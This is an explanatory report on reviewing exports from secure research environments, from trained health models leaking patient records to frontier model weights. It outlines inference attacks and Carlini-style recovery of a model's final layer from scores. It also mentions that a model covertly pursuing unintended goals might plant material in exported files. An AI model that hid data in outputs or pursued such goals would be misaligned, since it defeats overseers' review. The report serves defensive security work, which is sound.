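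If two reviewers make errors independently, and each one's miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, the chance that both miss a problem rises from about 1.4% to 9%. The real increase could be larger or smaller, since both reviewers may find the same cases difficult.

Checking a table differs from reading an X-ray because the checker has written rules, can count the cells and may spend ten minutes on a request. Many of the problems are also common. OpenSAFELY's checkers, for example, get regular practice at spotting unrounded counts. The effect probably matters most for problems that come up once in several years, such as a harmful saturated regression or records disguised as results. A service could have a very low average miss rate and still miss most of these, because common problems would dominate the average.

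This difficulty would be extreme for checkers who review exports beside model weights. Most of them might never see a real attempt at theft, so they would get no practice at catching one, and their employer would have no misses to count. The mammogram study suggests measuring checkers' performance by planting known test cases in the ordinary queue, rarely enough that they don't start to expect them.

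## Checking trained models before they leave a data service

Checkers sometimes miss problems even in tables, which they can read, and they can't read most trained machine-learning models. These models are the one kind of output whose parameters data services already have to review. A researcher might train a model on hospital records to predict which patients will be readmitted, then ask to take it out so that hospitals can use it. Refusing the request would keep patients from benefiting from the model, but releasing the model may also release some of the records.

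Much of the guidance comes from GRAIMATTER, a British project whose main report is DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). Members of the team had earlier interviewed 14 British and six foreign data services, and none had a mature process for checking models.

### How a model gives away records

A decision tree sorts people by asking a series of simple questions, and makes the same prediction for everyone who ends up in the same final group, or leaf. Here is an invented tree for the readmissions study:

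| Leaf | Patients | Predicted chance of readmission |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or under | 240 | 5% |
| Over 65, no diabetes | 150 | 14% |
| Over 65, diabetes, ward A or B | 31 | 29% |
| Over 65, diabetes, ward C | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a leaf of a decision tree contains only one patient, an elderly diabetic on ward C. Anyone who knows her can learn from the tree that she went back to hospital. A checker could spot this leaf as easily as a count of one in a table. But a random forest combines many trees, and even if every leaf contains ten people, the overlap between leaves of different trees may single out one of them.

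Some models store whole records. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by finding the most similar people in its training data, so its file has to contain all of their records. A support vector machine keeps only some records, but in a GRAIMATTER case study that used public, anonymised hospital data, one contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records. The researchers couldn't delete these copies because the model wouldn't work without them. Even a simple regression can cause this problem, since a standard R command saves the training data with the result by default.

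A model can also reveal who was in its training data, even if it doesn't store their records, because models often make more confident predictions about people they were trained on. A membership inference attack uses this difference to work out whether a particular person was in the data. DARE UK gives an invented example of a model that predicts whether drug users will become insolvent. The model gives people from the study it was trained on a probability of about 75% or 25%, and everyone else about 50%. An employment agency could use these predictions to tell which job applicants took part in the study, and so which ones probably use drugs.

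An attribute inference attack fills in a missing fact about someone. In another of GRAIMATTER's examples, the team trained a cancer-risk model on 200 made-up patients, including a politician whose age, smoking, diabetes and asthma were public knowledge. The attacker didn't know the politician's weight category or blood pressure, so he tried all 20 combinations. The model's confidence was 93.8% for one combination and below 58% for all the others, which strongly suggested that the high-scoring combination was correct.

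### Why reading the file doesn't help

Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that a very large statistical model may have a hundred coefficients, but a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters, usually in a binary file. Many of these parameters, like regression coefficients, depend on everybody in the data, but a model with so many parameters can fit one unusual person almost exactly. A checker could not detect this by looking at any individual parameter.

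Ritchie and colleagues also consider deliberate theft a more serious concern with models than with tables. A medical image or a genome is valuable as a whole record, and there are many places to hide one in a file of a million numbers. They knew of no clear procedure for finding such data. Most output checking assumes that the researcher is honest, and that assumption is therefore weaker for models.

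### From first meeting to release request

Staff can't judge a finished model file by reading it, so they have to start checking much earlier than they would with a table. DARE UK recommends that the researcher and the service agree at the start on the type of model, who will use it and which facts about people are sensitive. A researcher who plans to export a support vector machine can then choose another type of model before spending months on the first. The service also sets aside some records for later tests, which the researcher never sees.

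The researcher can then train the model with safer settings. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that provides modified versions of common training commands. The service keeps its limits in a file that researchers can read but not change. For example, the standard software lets a leaf in a decision tree contain one person, while GRAIMATTER's sample limits require at least five. Under that limit, the tree above could not have had a separate leaf for the patient on ward C.

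Researchers can override the warnings, but the checkers will see that they did. SACRO-ML also saves a copy of the model after training and compares it with the one submitted for release. In one of GRAIMATTER's sample reports, the software recommended refusing a model that somebody had trained with a minimum leaf size of 2 before changing the recorded setting to 10.

When the researcher asks to export the model, staff carry out several checks:

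1. They run it on the records they set aside. If it does much worse than the researcher reported, it may be overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the people in the training data.
2. They compare the size of the file with the size of the training data. The model should normally be far smaller, although some large neural networks are an exception.
3. They read the training code and make sure the file is in a standard format that they can open and inspect.
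4. They attack the model.

The simplest test attack gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Staff collect the model's predictions for people in the training data and for people they kept out of it. They tell an attack program which group half of these people belong to, and it guesses the group for the rest. A real attacker with this much information would hardly need the model, so it is reassuring if the program guesses poorly. However, this test uses only the model's predictions, and someone who has the model file can also examine its parameters.

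The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is more realistic but takes much more computing. The tester trains perhaps 100 more models on similar data to learn how large a model's error on a given person tends to be with and without that person in the training data. The tester then checks which case better fits the error of the model under review on that person.

### Why an average score can mislead

A common measure of an attack is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen person from the training data higher than a randomly chosen person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect attack.

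DARE UK shows how this measure can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack scores 100 people who were in the training data and 100 who weren't. It identifies 10 members and 10 outsiders with certainty and guesses at random for the other 180 people. A random pair includes at least one of the 20 people it is sure about with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so

AUC = 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.595.

With groups of this size, guessing can produce values from about 0.38 to 0.62, so the model looks safe. But the attack has exposed 10 people with certainty, and no service would release a table that did this. SACRO-ML therefore also reports how well an attack does on the people it is most confident about. Here, the 10 highest scores all belong to members and the 10 lowest to outsiders.

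### What the experiments found

The GRAIMATTER team ran 1,066,950 experiments on tabular health data, using several types of model and a wide range of settings, to find out whether a service could approve settings once and then stop testing. It couldn't, because with many settings for random forests, the attack failed completely on one dataset (an AUC of 0.5) and succeeded completely on another (1.0).

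Later work suggests that services can at least identify risky settings in advance. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. They used results from one hospital dataset to write simple rules for spotting the riskiest 20% of settings, then tested the rules on five other datasets. One rule flags decision trees that can grow more than seven levels deep and have small leaves.

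The rules were right about 90–95% of the time, but calling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time. A more useful measure is the share of high-risk settings they caught, which was between 78% and 98%, depending on the dataset and type of model. Avoiding these settings also had little effect on performance. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best available model's AUC at its intended task by only 0.005, and lowered the attack's AUC by 0.13.

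Preen and Smith also tried quick checks on the finished model, adapted from the rules for tables and regressions. The checks flag groups that are too small, too many parameters for the number of records, and predictions that rule out an outcome. Models that failed the combined check were vulnerable to LiRA in all but a few cases, but many that passed were vulnerable too. The checks can therefore justify refusing a release but not approving one. They are now part of SACRO-ML, according to PyPI, the public index of Python software.

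It is less clear how much these attacks would matter in practice. Preen and Smith counted how many members LiRA could identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members, and the result was distinguishable from guessing in just 451 combinations. Some of the datasets had fewer than 2,000 patients, so this test probably had little power to detect a leak. When they compared the two ends of the attack's ranking instead, nearly all the results were statistically significant. The same attack could therefore give a checker a reassuring or a worrying result, depending on the measure she used.

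GRAIMATTER's literature search in 2022 found no data breach from a trained model. This is only mildly reassuring, because few health models had left data services by then.

### When the answer is "it depends"

RELEASE-AI, a framework from some of the same researchers, first sorts models by what they produce. For models that store records, the *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) gives the options of anonymising the training data or keeping the model on a controlled server where trusted users can query it. For other groups, it says that staff can only estimate the risk by simulating attacks. These groups include many of the models researchers want to export, and the test results are often inconclusive.

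One reason is that the risk depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose an attack correctly flags 80% of the people in the training data and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. If a share A of the people the attacker is considering were in the training data, the chance that a flagged person really was is

0.8A / (0.8A + 0.2(1 − A)).

The chance that a person flagged by an attack on the model was in the training data depends on what the attacker already knows. With the same model and attack, it is only 4% for a stranger testing a population of whom 1% were in the data, but 80% for someone who knows that the person attended a clinic where half the patients were in the data. The harm also varies, since being in a study of drug users reveals much more about a person than being in a general health survey.

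Specialists also disagree about what counts as disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues write that computer scientists tend to ask how often an attacker would be right, while data services also worry about someone wrongly believing they have identified a person. Nobody has settled whether one revealing leaf matters in a decision tree with thousands of leaves, or how closely a reconstructed scan must resemble the original to count as a breach.

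*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the fuller version of RELEASE-AI, which has 28 statements covering a project from design to release. Each statement specifies who is responsible for a step and whether they must, should or could take it. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a leak, which should help services decide how closely to examine each project. Somebody still has to decide what test result is acceptable.

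Whoever checks a trained model needs to understand machine learning. DARE UK thinks a few days of training may be enough for someone who already has a lot of experience with it, but probably not for anyone else. It suggests that services share a pool of experts. At the University of Dundee's data service, a technical expert attacks each model with full access to its parameters and writes a report, according to HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. This takes far longer than checking a table, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that a project usually exports one final model, so services have time to review it in detail.

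The organisations that own the data may not be able to question the expert's conclusion. In a workshop described in Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report DARE UK*, data owners said they lacked the expertise to feel comfortable assessing AI projects and relied on the data service. They also felt that simulated attacks gave adequate assurance. That seems too trusting, because a simulation tests only attacks people have already thought of, and the service can't take back a released model when someone finds a better attack.

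### Releasing the file or answering queries

For a model in the middle group, the service can keep the file on a server and let approved users send queries.

| | Release the file | Answer queries on a server |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do | Examine the parameters and make unlimited queries | Make only the queries the server allows |
| If a new attack appears | Nobody can recall the copies | The operator can tighten the limits or close access |
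| Use by other researchers | Easy to reproduce and build on | Harder |
| Main cost | Testing before release | Hosting, contracts and monitoring |

DARE UK doesn't prefer either option in general. Queries seem the better choice when the data are very sensitive and the tests are inconclusive, because the operator can correct a mistake. But limiting the number of queries isn't enough, because the attack on the politician needed only 20, which a busy clinic might send in a morning. The operator also has to control who can use the model and what they can ask, for instance by accepting only the details of real patients. DARE UK recommends having an outside party test the limits, and warns that limits built into software on the user's own machine are much easier to break than those on a server.

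A data service protects records, and it checks a model's parameters only because they may contain traces of those records. If the tests find none, the researcher can take out every parameter. In an environment that holds model weights, the parameters themselves are secret, so a model would have to stay inside even if it passed every membership inference test. The reviewer there checks whether other files, such as tables and columns of activations, contain the parameters or reveal something about them.

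## What a reviewer can and cannot see when the secret is the weights

A 5 MB file of activations holds about 2.5 million numbers at two bytes each. A reviewer who read one number a second, day and night, would take about a month to finish. She still wouldn't know whether the file was safe to release, because a column of activations looks much like a column of weights.

Output checking in data services relies on assumptions about which results do harm and how honest researchers are. Experienced checkers rarely need to think about these assumptions. When the secret is a model's weights, some of them still hold, others fail, and for a few the opposite is true.

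### From small counts to large volumes

A single cell in a table of patients can reveal that a particular man is seriously ill, but nobody could do anything with a single weight from a developer's best model, and a thousand weights would be hardly more useful. The model passes every input through a long series of layers, so a thief would need nearly all of the weights to run it.

At two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes, which is a lot of exports:

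2 terabytes / 5 megabytes = 400,000 exports.

At roughly 200 files a month, OpenSAFELY's pace in late 2022, checkers would need 167 years to release them all.

Some models would fit into fewer exports. Engineers often store weights less precisely to save memory, and at half a byte per weight the same model would fit into 100,000 exports. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 2,800 exports. Size therefore protects the largest models best, and only if somebody tracks the total amount exported.

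RAND (2024), a US research organisation, bases its advice on protecting weights partly on their size. The most advanced models take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND adds that most people who use the weights don't need to read them freely, so a developer can put them behind software that runs the model without handing over the file. OpenSAFELY protects health records in a similar way, by running researchers' code for them. Where such software works, a researcher can't simply copy the weights into an export, and the reviewer is a second safeguard. But some research requires reading the weights directly, and then the reviewer matters more.

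Checkers in research data services worry about statistics based on only a few people. A reviewer of exports from a system that holds model weights has to worry about large files, and the safest export is usually the shortest. Summarising helps in both settings, but for different reasons. An average of patients' ages protects people by combining their data, while an average of 2.5 million activations protects the model by discarding nearly all the numbers.

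Volume also matters for plain text. In distillation, someone trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers, which copies much of what the first can do without access to its weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with large numbers of automated queries. Their report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. An evaluator's transcripts could also be used for distillation. The reviewer would see ordinary questions and sensible answers, and only the quantity and range of subjects might seem odd.

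### Who might be trying

Green and colleagues assume that researchers don't hide information in files, don't falsify outputs to extract data, and tell the truth when they ask for an exception. The guide rates the evidence for all three assumptions as good, but notes that some services worry about hidden information. The assumptions seem right for most academic research, and the UK Biobank listings stand out because such cases are rare.

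Model weights are a more tempting target. RAND cites estimates that the computing power to train two leading models of 2023 cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that cost. To run the model, they need only computers and a description of its structure, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

RAND therefore starts from the attacker. It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, use the same categories, which run as follows:

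| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC3, insiders | Fewer resources, but access to sensitive systems | Not given | Disgruntled employees |
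| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

An outside evaluator who works beside the weights has much the same access as an insider, so an export review that can't cope with OC3 is too weak. States are also a threat. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job and using access the organisation has approved. An evaluator could be honest when she signs her contract and come under pressure later. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one.

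Good evidence that researchers are honest doesn't settle the matter, because it is evidence about most researchers. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 approved researchers would never steal anything. If 200 of them work in the environment over several years, the chance that at least one is a thief is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%.

In a research data service, output checking is mostly a matter of catching careless mistakes. When the secret is a model's weights, careless mistakes are unlikely to reveal it, and most of the risk comes from the rare person who tries to steal it.

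In one well-known case, a model leaked after it was shared with approved researchers. Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, since Meta didn't mean to make the model public. But someone with a copy presumably chose to post it, which data services assume approved researchers won't do. The researchers held their own copies, so there was no export review. The leak is therefore evidence about how people behave when they have the weights, but not about how well reviewers perform.

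The request may also come from someone other than the person the developer approved, as apparently happened at UK Biobank. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen passwords, and accounts left open after a project ends, as problems that make every other risk worse. A reviewer who trusts a request because she knows the researcher could be wrong about who sent it.

A researcher working beside model weights may ask to export text or code that the model wrote, a possibility that a data service never has to consider. Hurel and colleagues concentrate on human attackers, but they describe model misbehaviour, such as covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend, as a separate category of security problem. If the model put something in a file that shouldn't be there, an honest researcher could export it unknowingly.

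Even an expert can miss deliberately hidden content when inspecting a file by eye. Finding nothing wrong is therefore some evidence against a careless mistake, but very little evidence against theft. A reviewer can still check facts that don't depend on spotting hidden content, such as the size of the file, how much the same project has already taken out and whether the research needs this file at all.

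### Results that add up

Language models are vulnerable to an attack much like differencing between tables. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that many ordinary query results could be combined to reveal part of a commercial model.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before it picks the next one, it has computed a list of internal numbers, and its final layer turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

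scores = W × internal numbers.

W is a grid of weights with one row per token and one column per internal number. The number of columns is called the hidden dimension, or the width of the model, and is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Because so many scores come from so few numbers, the scores follow a pattern. Here is an invented model with a vocabulary of four words and a width of two:

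| Prompt | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The third row is the first minus the second. Every further row would also be some mixture of the first two, so anyone can tell that the width is two from enough rows, though not from any single row. Carlini and colleagues couldn't find the width of an open model called Pythia 1.4B from fewer than 2,048 queries. Its width was 2,048, so further queries added nothing new.

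The same rows also contain the final layer, up to an unknown mathematical transformation. Commercial services didn't show users all the scores, but they let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and Carlini and colleagues used this to work out the hidden scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a widely used model, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

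This was a small part of each model. In LLaMA 7B the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version it is 0.4%. The amount of data needed also rises steeply with the size of the secret. These are rough minimums for LLaMA 7B, at two bytes per number:

| What someone wants to know | Data needed | Exports of 5 MB |
|---|---|---|
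| Width | 34 MB | 7 |
| Final layer | 262 MB | 53 |
| Whole model | 14 GB | 2,800 |

So a limit that makes it practically impossible to remove the whole model could still let out the facts at the top of the table. Some of these facts don't need a calculation. For example, a file of activations often has one column for each internal number, so counting the columns gives the model's width.

OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the 2024 work. Most commercial providers now show at most the score of the token the model chose, and users can't adjust scores. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives. Its method, NightVision, uses strange prompts that make the next token very hard to predict. It repeats each prompt until the same set of tokens has appeared under every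 prompt, which produces a table like the one above. It also measures how long the model takes to begin answering, which depends partly on the number of layers.

On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, estimates of the number of layers and parameters were off by about 53% on average. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which could cost up to $1 million at RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The restrictions don't fully hide a model's structure, as Ellis and colleagues conclude, but they seem to have worked rather well. In 2024 someone could get a whole layer for the price of a meal, whereas the new method gives only a rough idea of the model's dimensions and none of its weights.

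A researcher in a weight-holding environment may not face these restrictions, even with only grey-box access. If the reviewer approves the export of many raw scores, she reopens the route that providers closed to the public. The request would look normal, because plenty of honest research uses such scores.

Gradients may be riskier to export. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier research in which someone who could compute the gradients of a small two-layer network could copy it almost exactly. They explain that such methods don't scale to commercial language models, which are far larger and more complicated. But two of the obstacles they mention, that outsiders can submit only text and see only rounded outputs, may not apply to a white-box researcher. Nobody has shown that exported gradients would give away a leading model, but a cautious reviewer would still treat a large file of them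 differently from a large file of test results.

Even a short table of test results can contain clues about a model's size. Response times help to estimate the number of layers. Ellis and colleagues also describe a method by Li that estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, because a model needs more parameters to memorise more facts. A reviewer can remove a column of response times that the research doesn't need, but she can't reasonably remove the scores on a knowledge test, because they are the result that the evaluator came for. Developers will have to accept that evaluation reveals roughly how large a model is.

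Ritchie's advice to ignore earlier releases is therefore wrong for exports reviewed beside model weights. The reviewer needs a running total for each project, like the one the US Census Bureau requires for each sample. Hurel and colleagues also warn that someone with long-term access can extract information gradually.

### Many exports, many chances to notice

A thief who needs many exports has to get past the reviewer many times. If she misses a share m of the exports that contain stolen material, and he sends k of them, the chance that she catches at least one is

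1 − m^k.

Suppose the reviewer misses 90% of the exports that contain stolen weights. Over 20 such exports, she still has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of catching at least one. On average, the first one she catches would be the tenth. By then, nine exports would have left with at most 45 MB of a two-terabyte file, about one part in 44,000, which is too little for the thief to run.

The same reviewer would fail badly in a data service. If the nine files held patients' records, every person in them would already have lost their privacy. With weights, catching a leak late is often good enough, which is one of the few ways they are easier to protect than patient data.

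Data checkers are used to sending a file back with a detailed explanation, which improves the next request, and looking at the corrected version. Green and colleagues admit that checkers have to assume a researcher who resubmits is trying to fix the problem, and that this assumption is weak. Some researchers only want to know the least they can do to get through. In an export review, a thief would find the explanation even more useful, because it would tell him what the reviewer noticed and could help him make the next theft harder to detect.

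The formula has a more serious weakness. It treats every review as a fresh chance to notice, as if the reviewer rolled a die each time. If the thief has hidden the material so that none of the checks can detect it, then m is 1, and

1 − 1^k = 0

for any number of exports. Reviewing 400,000 files would be no better than reviewing one.

In practice the reviewer won't know which situation she is in. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her checks can detect the thief's approach at all, in which case she still misses 90% of his exports, and a 70% chance that they can't. The table compares this with the simple formula:

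| Exports with stolen material | Chance of a catch if every review is a fresh chance | Chance of a catch if the checks may be blind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 88% | 26% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

In the last column, more exports eventually add little to the chance, which never rises above 30%. A second reviewer who uses the same checks doesn't raise that limit, but a different kind of check might. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the simple formula makes review look much safer than it is whenever the same blind spot affects every review.

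A file can't carry more data than its own size, however well somebody has hidden the contents. Twenty exports of 5 MB can hold at most 100 MB, or 0.005% of a two-terabyte model, even if the reviewer misses everything hidden in them. Counting exported bytes therefore protects the weights more dependably than reading the files, although RAND's experts argued heatedly about how much a limit on output would interfere with legitimate work.

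### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Counting the bytes in an export does not protect small secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Some insights that took years to find can be explained in a few sentences. People at the researchers' workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

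Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that secrets such as training methods have no natural "size defense". A 5 MB text file can hold about 800,000 words, and describing a training method might take 200. Any size limit strict enough to block that description would also block the evaluator's report.

The harm is different too. Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them at once, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. But that person can reuse the method for every later model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods are worth more than any single model.

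A data checker's skills become useful again when the secret is small. If a comment in a researcher's code explains how the developer selected its training data, a knowledgeable reviewer can recognise the problem and ask the researcher to delete the comment, much as a data checker would with a remark about a single dominant company. Reading the text of an export to find small secrets is worth the time, though reading the numbers isn't.

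A reviewer can recognise a secret only if she already knows it. A data service can publish the rule "no cell below 10" without disclosing anything about its patients, but a developer would give away its secrets by publishing a list of the training methods that researchers mustn't mention. It can't circulate the list widely among its own staff either, because the main protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is to tell each person only what they need to know. A reviewer who handles exports from every project would need to know more secrets than almost anyone else, and would become a target herself.

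Keeping such information out of the environment is often the better protection, because an evaluator who never sees the training notes can't export them, by accident or on purpose. But evaluators have good reasons to want training data and documents about how the developer designed the model, and the deepest level of access that Hurel and colleagues describe includes both. Evaluators can also remember what they read, which no export review can prevent. RAND notes that a model's structure can likewise leave "in the mind of an engineer", and data services have the same problem when a researcher remembers a striking case.

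Another kind of small secret comes from the evaluation itself. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards may be able to describe it in a paragraph. A reviewer would easily see that the paragraph is dangerous, but finding such weaknesses is part of the evaluator's job, and if the description were blocked altogether, nobody outside the developer could confirm it. Hurel and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how and when evaluators disclose what they find. The reviewer then has to decide who may receive the paragraph, whereas a data checker usually decides only whether an output can leave.

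### Which assumptions carry over

| Assumption in a data service | Beside model weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single number can do harm | One parameter reveals nothing, and a thief needs nearly all of them | Fails |
| Large numbers are safer than small ones | Large exports are more dangerous than small ones | Reverses |
| Researchers don't hide data in files | Insiders and states may have strong reasons to | Fails |
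| A trained reader can recognise a dangerous output | She can with training methods and ways around safeguards, but not with columns of numbers | Holds only for readable secrets |
| Harmless outputs can do harm together | Thousands of ordinary results can reveal a layer | Holds |
| Checkers can usually judge each request on its own | The running total matters more than any one file | Reverses |
| Catching a problem late is too late | The first exports hold a tiny share of the weights, though one can hold a whole training method | Reverses for weights, holds for small secrets |
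| Detailed feedback improves the next request | It can also teach a thief what reviewers notice | Reverses if the researcher is dishonest |
| The service can publish its rules | It can publish a size limit, but not a list of secret methods | Holds for weights, fails for small secrets |
| Nobody can recall a released file | Nobody can recall a released file | Holds |

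## Setting release rules for exports beside model weights

A reviewer who can't recognise stolen weights in a file can still control which program produced the file, how large it is and how much the same project has already taken out. Release rules for a weight-holding environment should therefore rest mainly on those facts, and ask people to read only what they can judge. A developer could set up such rules in seven steps:

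1. List every type of export that researchers are likely to need.
2. Sort the types into runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens.
3. Fix a format and maximum size for each type, and put a hard limit on the total that can leave.
4. Approve the code that will produce an export before it runs.
5. Where possible, generate the result again from the approved code and release that copy.
6. Review by hand whatever staff can't regenerate.
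7. Log every request, file and decision.

Data services already carry out some version of most of these steps, but no organisation seems to have taken all seven beside the weights of a leading model.

### Listing and sorting exports

Two practices from data services are useful for setting release rules. The services group results by mathematical form, as in Ritchie's statbarns, so that staff don't need a separate rule for every statistic. The strictest services also refuse any output that isn't on an approved list, as microdata.no did.

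A list for model research can start from the types of access evaluators get. Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access, from ordinary queries to the computing infrastructure. Each type of access leads to fairly predictable exports. Queries produce scores and transcripts, while access to the model's internals produces activations and tools built from them.

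For each type of export, the developer has to add three facts that a data service wouldn't need: how many bytes a normal example takes up, what an honest example reveals about the model, and whether staff could produce the same file by running approved code. The developer also has to rethink the labels "safe" and "unsafe", because a statistic that doesn't identify any patient may still reveal a weight.

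The four classes might then look like this:

| Class | Exports beside model weights | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Runners | Tables of test scores, counts of refusals | Software checks the format and size and releases them |
| Repeaters | Transcripts, written findings, small tools such as a linear probe | A trained reviewer considers the context |
| Strangers | A new kind of result, such as a chart of how much each word in a prompt affected the answer | An expert decides, then writes a rule for the next one |
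| Aliens | Raw activations, large files of gradients, large trained tools, any part of the weights | Software refuses them |

The main change is that the developer can decide how to treat some aliens in advance. In a data service, a manager may have to consider each one because nobody can predict what researchers will ask for, but a developer can predict that somebody will ask for raw activations.

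Alves and Ritchie estimate that strangers make up 1–2% of requests at data services. The share will probably be higher for exports beside model weights, because research on model internals is young and often produces new kinds of results. Operators of a new environment should therefore plan for more expert time than a data service of the same size needs.

### Formats, sizes and the outbound limit

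OpenSAFELY's limits of 16 MB per file and 5,000 rows per table mainly keep files readable. For exports beside model weights, the format should also leave little room for hidden data. For example, 300 test scores exported at full precision, with 8 bytes per score, take up 2,400 bytes. That is enough for nearly 400 words of plain text, and a thief could describe a training method in 200 words.

If the evaluator has to round each score to three digits, a score can take only about 1,000 values, or about 10 bits. The whole table can then hold 375 bytes, or about 60 words. Someone could fit in more by compressing the text, so rounding doesn't remove the problem. But an honest researcher loses almost nothing by rounding, because the difference between 71.3% and 71.2846% is meaningless on a test of a few hundred questions.

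Graphs need a similar rule because an image's pixel values can hide a lot of data. Researchers should export the counts behind a graph and draw it outside the secure environment, as OpenSAFELY and the Honest Broker Service already prefer.

Software limits stop working if the software fails or if someone who takes control of the machine switches them off, so the last limit should be in hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hardware limit. SL5, or Security Level 5, is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop attacks by the most capable states. The proposal comes from a non-profit task force whose working groups include security engineers from leading AI companies.

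Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated groups of machines called Weight Enclaves. Hardware on the outgoing connection would limit how fast data could leave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long "even if attempts go undetected". The developer would also count the outgoing bytes and watch for hidden messages, but the hardware limit would still hold if those measures failed.

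The March 2026 draft doesn't give a rate, and lists the right threshold among its open questions. The arithmetic is simple, though. If a developer wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least ten years, the limit is

2,000,000,000,000 bytes / 315,000,000 seconds = about 6,300 bytes per second.

That is slightly slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. A 5 MB export would take 13 minutes, which few evaluators would mind. But a thief who stored the weights at half a byte each would need only two and a half years, so the developer should base the calculation on the smallest copy still worth stealing.

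A limit on speed has several gaps that other rules have to fill:

- **Parts of the model are much smaller than the whole.** With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, the final layer takes up 3.3 GB and could leave in six days. A separate limit of 100 MB per project would spread the same theft over 33 projects, or about eight at half a byte per weight.
- **Customers need far more output than evaluators.** Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This would fail if the same machines also answered millions of customers, so evaluators should have their own copy of the model with its own exit.
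- **Large transfers can go by another route.** The SL5 draft lets a developer move larger amounts on encrypted physical media. An evaluator's exports shouldn't have this option, since it would defeat the limit.

None of this protects a secret that fits in a sentence.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for instance by combining them or removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. Combining results suits most evaluations, but removing the reasoning is often unsuitable because an evaluator looking for signs of deception may need to quote it.

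*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that developers can set tighter export limits by compressing text, because ordinary language compresses very well and weights generally don't. It also sketches a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model answers only very short questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the full text. That might work for customers, but an evaluator studying the most capable model would be reading the weaker model's text. Counting transcripts at their compressed size seems more useful. It would leave more of the export allowance for legitimate text, and a transcript that barely compressed would deserve a closer look.

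### Approving code before it runs

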